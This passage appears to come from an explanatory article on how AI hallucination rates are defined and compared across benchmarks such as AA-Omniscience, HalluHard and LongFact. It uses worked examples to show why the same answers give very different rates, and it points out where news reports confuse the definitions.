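- **Net score** is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads here too, with 67.
- **Hallucination rate** is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%.

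LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, could reach a low hallucination rate by declining to answer most questions, since the measure doesn't reward correct answers.

Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate can be calculated from its other two scores. If 79% of its answers are correct and its net score is 67, about 12% are incorrect. It doesn't give a correct answer to 21 of every 100 questions, and it gives a wrong answer to about 12 of those 21, so its hallucination rate is about 57%, give or take six points for rounding. The model with the most correct answers guesses wrong more than half the time when it doesn't have the right answer.

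Artificial Analysis charts the results by subject, colouring each subject on its own scale from the best-scoring model to the worst. Readers can see which model does best in law, but not whether law is harder than health. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 in business; and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Newer models have replaced all three, but the results show that the best model overall need not be the best in every subject.

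### Three error rates from the same answers

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 2 wrong and declines 48. A second model gets 90 right, gets 5 wrong and declines 5.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 2 of 100 (2%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 2 of 52 (3.8%) | 5 of 95 (5.3%) |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 2 of 50 (4%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
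| Net score | 48 | 85 |

The models are fairly close on the first two measures. The second model looks more than twelve times worse on the third measure, although it answers 40 more questions correctly and makes only three more mistakes. The third measure tests whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. The second measure shows how often an answer the user sees is wrong.

AA-Omniscience uses the third definition:

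$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{partially correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{not attempted}}$$

For law, research and medicine, HalluHard is closest to the second definition. It divides hallucinated claims by all the claims it could extract and verify, and doesn't count admissions of uncertainty as claims. For coding, it divides hallucinated responses by all responses, so its overall average mixes two kinds of rate. Ren and colleagues divide by all responses, as in the first definition.

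News reports sometimes confuse these definitions. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) describes the model as hallucinating at 4.2% "on factual questions", which sounds like a share of all questions. Voss also places the model among those that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. That leaves at most 55%, and 4.2% of those is at most about 2.3% of all questions.

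### One model, four rates

Even when two benchmarks use similar definitions, their questions can differ too much for their results to be compared. LongFact, for example, asks for long answers on well-documented subjects. An OpenAI chart shows that GPT-5, an older model, has a hallucination rate of about 1% on it with reasoning. The next table compares this result with three others for GPT-5 in reasoning mode.

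| Test | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, without search | About 1% | Claims |
| Real ChatGPT use, with search | 4.5% | Claims |
| HalluHard, without search | 64.8% | Cited claims, or whole responses for coding |
| AA-Omniscience, original version | 81% | Questions not answered correctly |

Differences in reasoning settings can't explain a gap this large. LongFact and HalluHard both count claims, but their results differ by a factor of about 60 because HalluHard asks about specialized material and checks every citation. AA-Omniscience's figure is high mostly because of how it defines the hallucination rate and because its questions are difficult. GPT-5 answered 39% of them correctly, and its hallucination rate of 81% is the share of the remaining 61% that it answered wrongly, which is about 49% of all questions.

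Studies also define errors differently. Ren and colleagues count a slip in algebra as a hallucination, and mathematics is one of their two worst topics. Fan and colleagues treat faulty reasoning as a separate problem and don't count it. The legal topic in the real conversations had a hallucination rate of 0%, while the lowest rate for law in HalluHard was 25.7%, for GPT-5.2 set to high reasoning effort. The legal questions in the real conversations include simple requests for definitions, while those in HalluHard include bar exam questions that call for exact citations.

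### Using a rate for a subject

Hallucination rates go out of date quickly. On HalluHard, GPT-5 without reasoning or search averaged 71.8%, and GPT-5.2, released four months later, averaged 58.8%. Results from the 15 configurations without search suggest that differences between subjects may last longer, but a new tool can change those too.

Avoiding the subjects with the highest hallucination rates would still leave most of the errors. If mathematics and dates are topics of average size in the real conversations, they contain about 40 of the 251 hallucinations. The other 211 or so are in topics with lower rates, where readers have less reason to be suspicious. Readers also can't tell from a topic's rate which of its answers are wrong.
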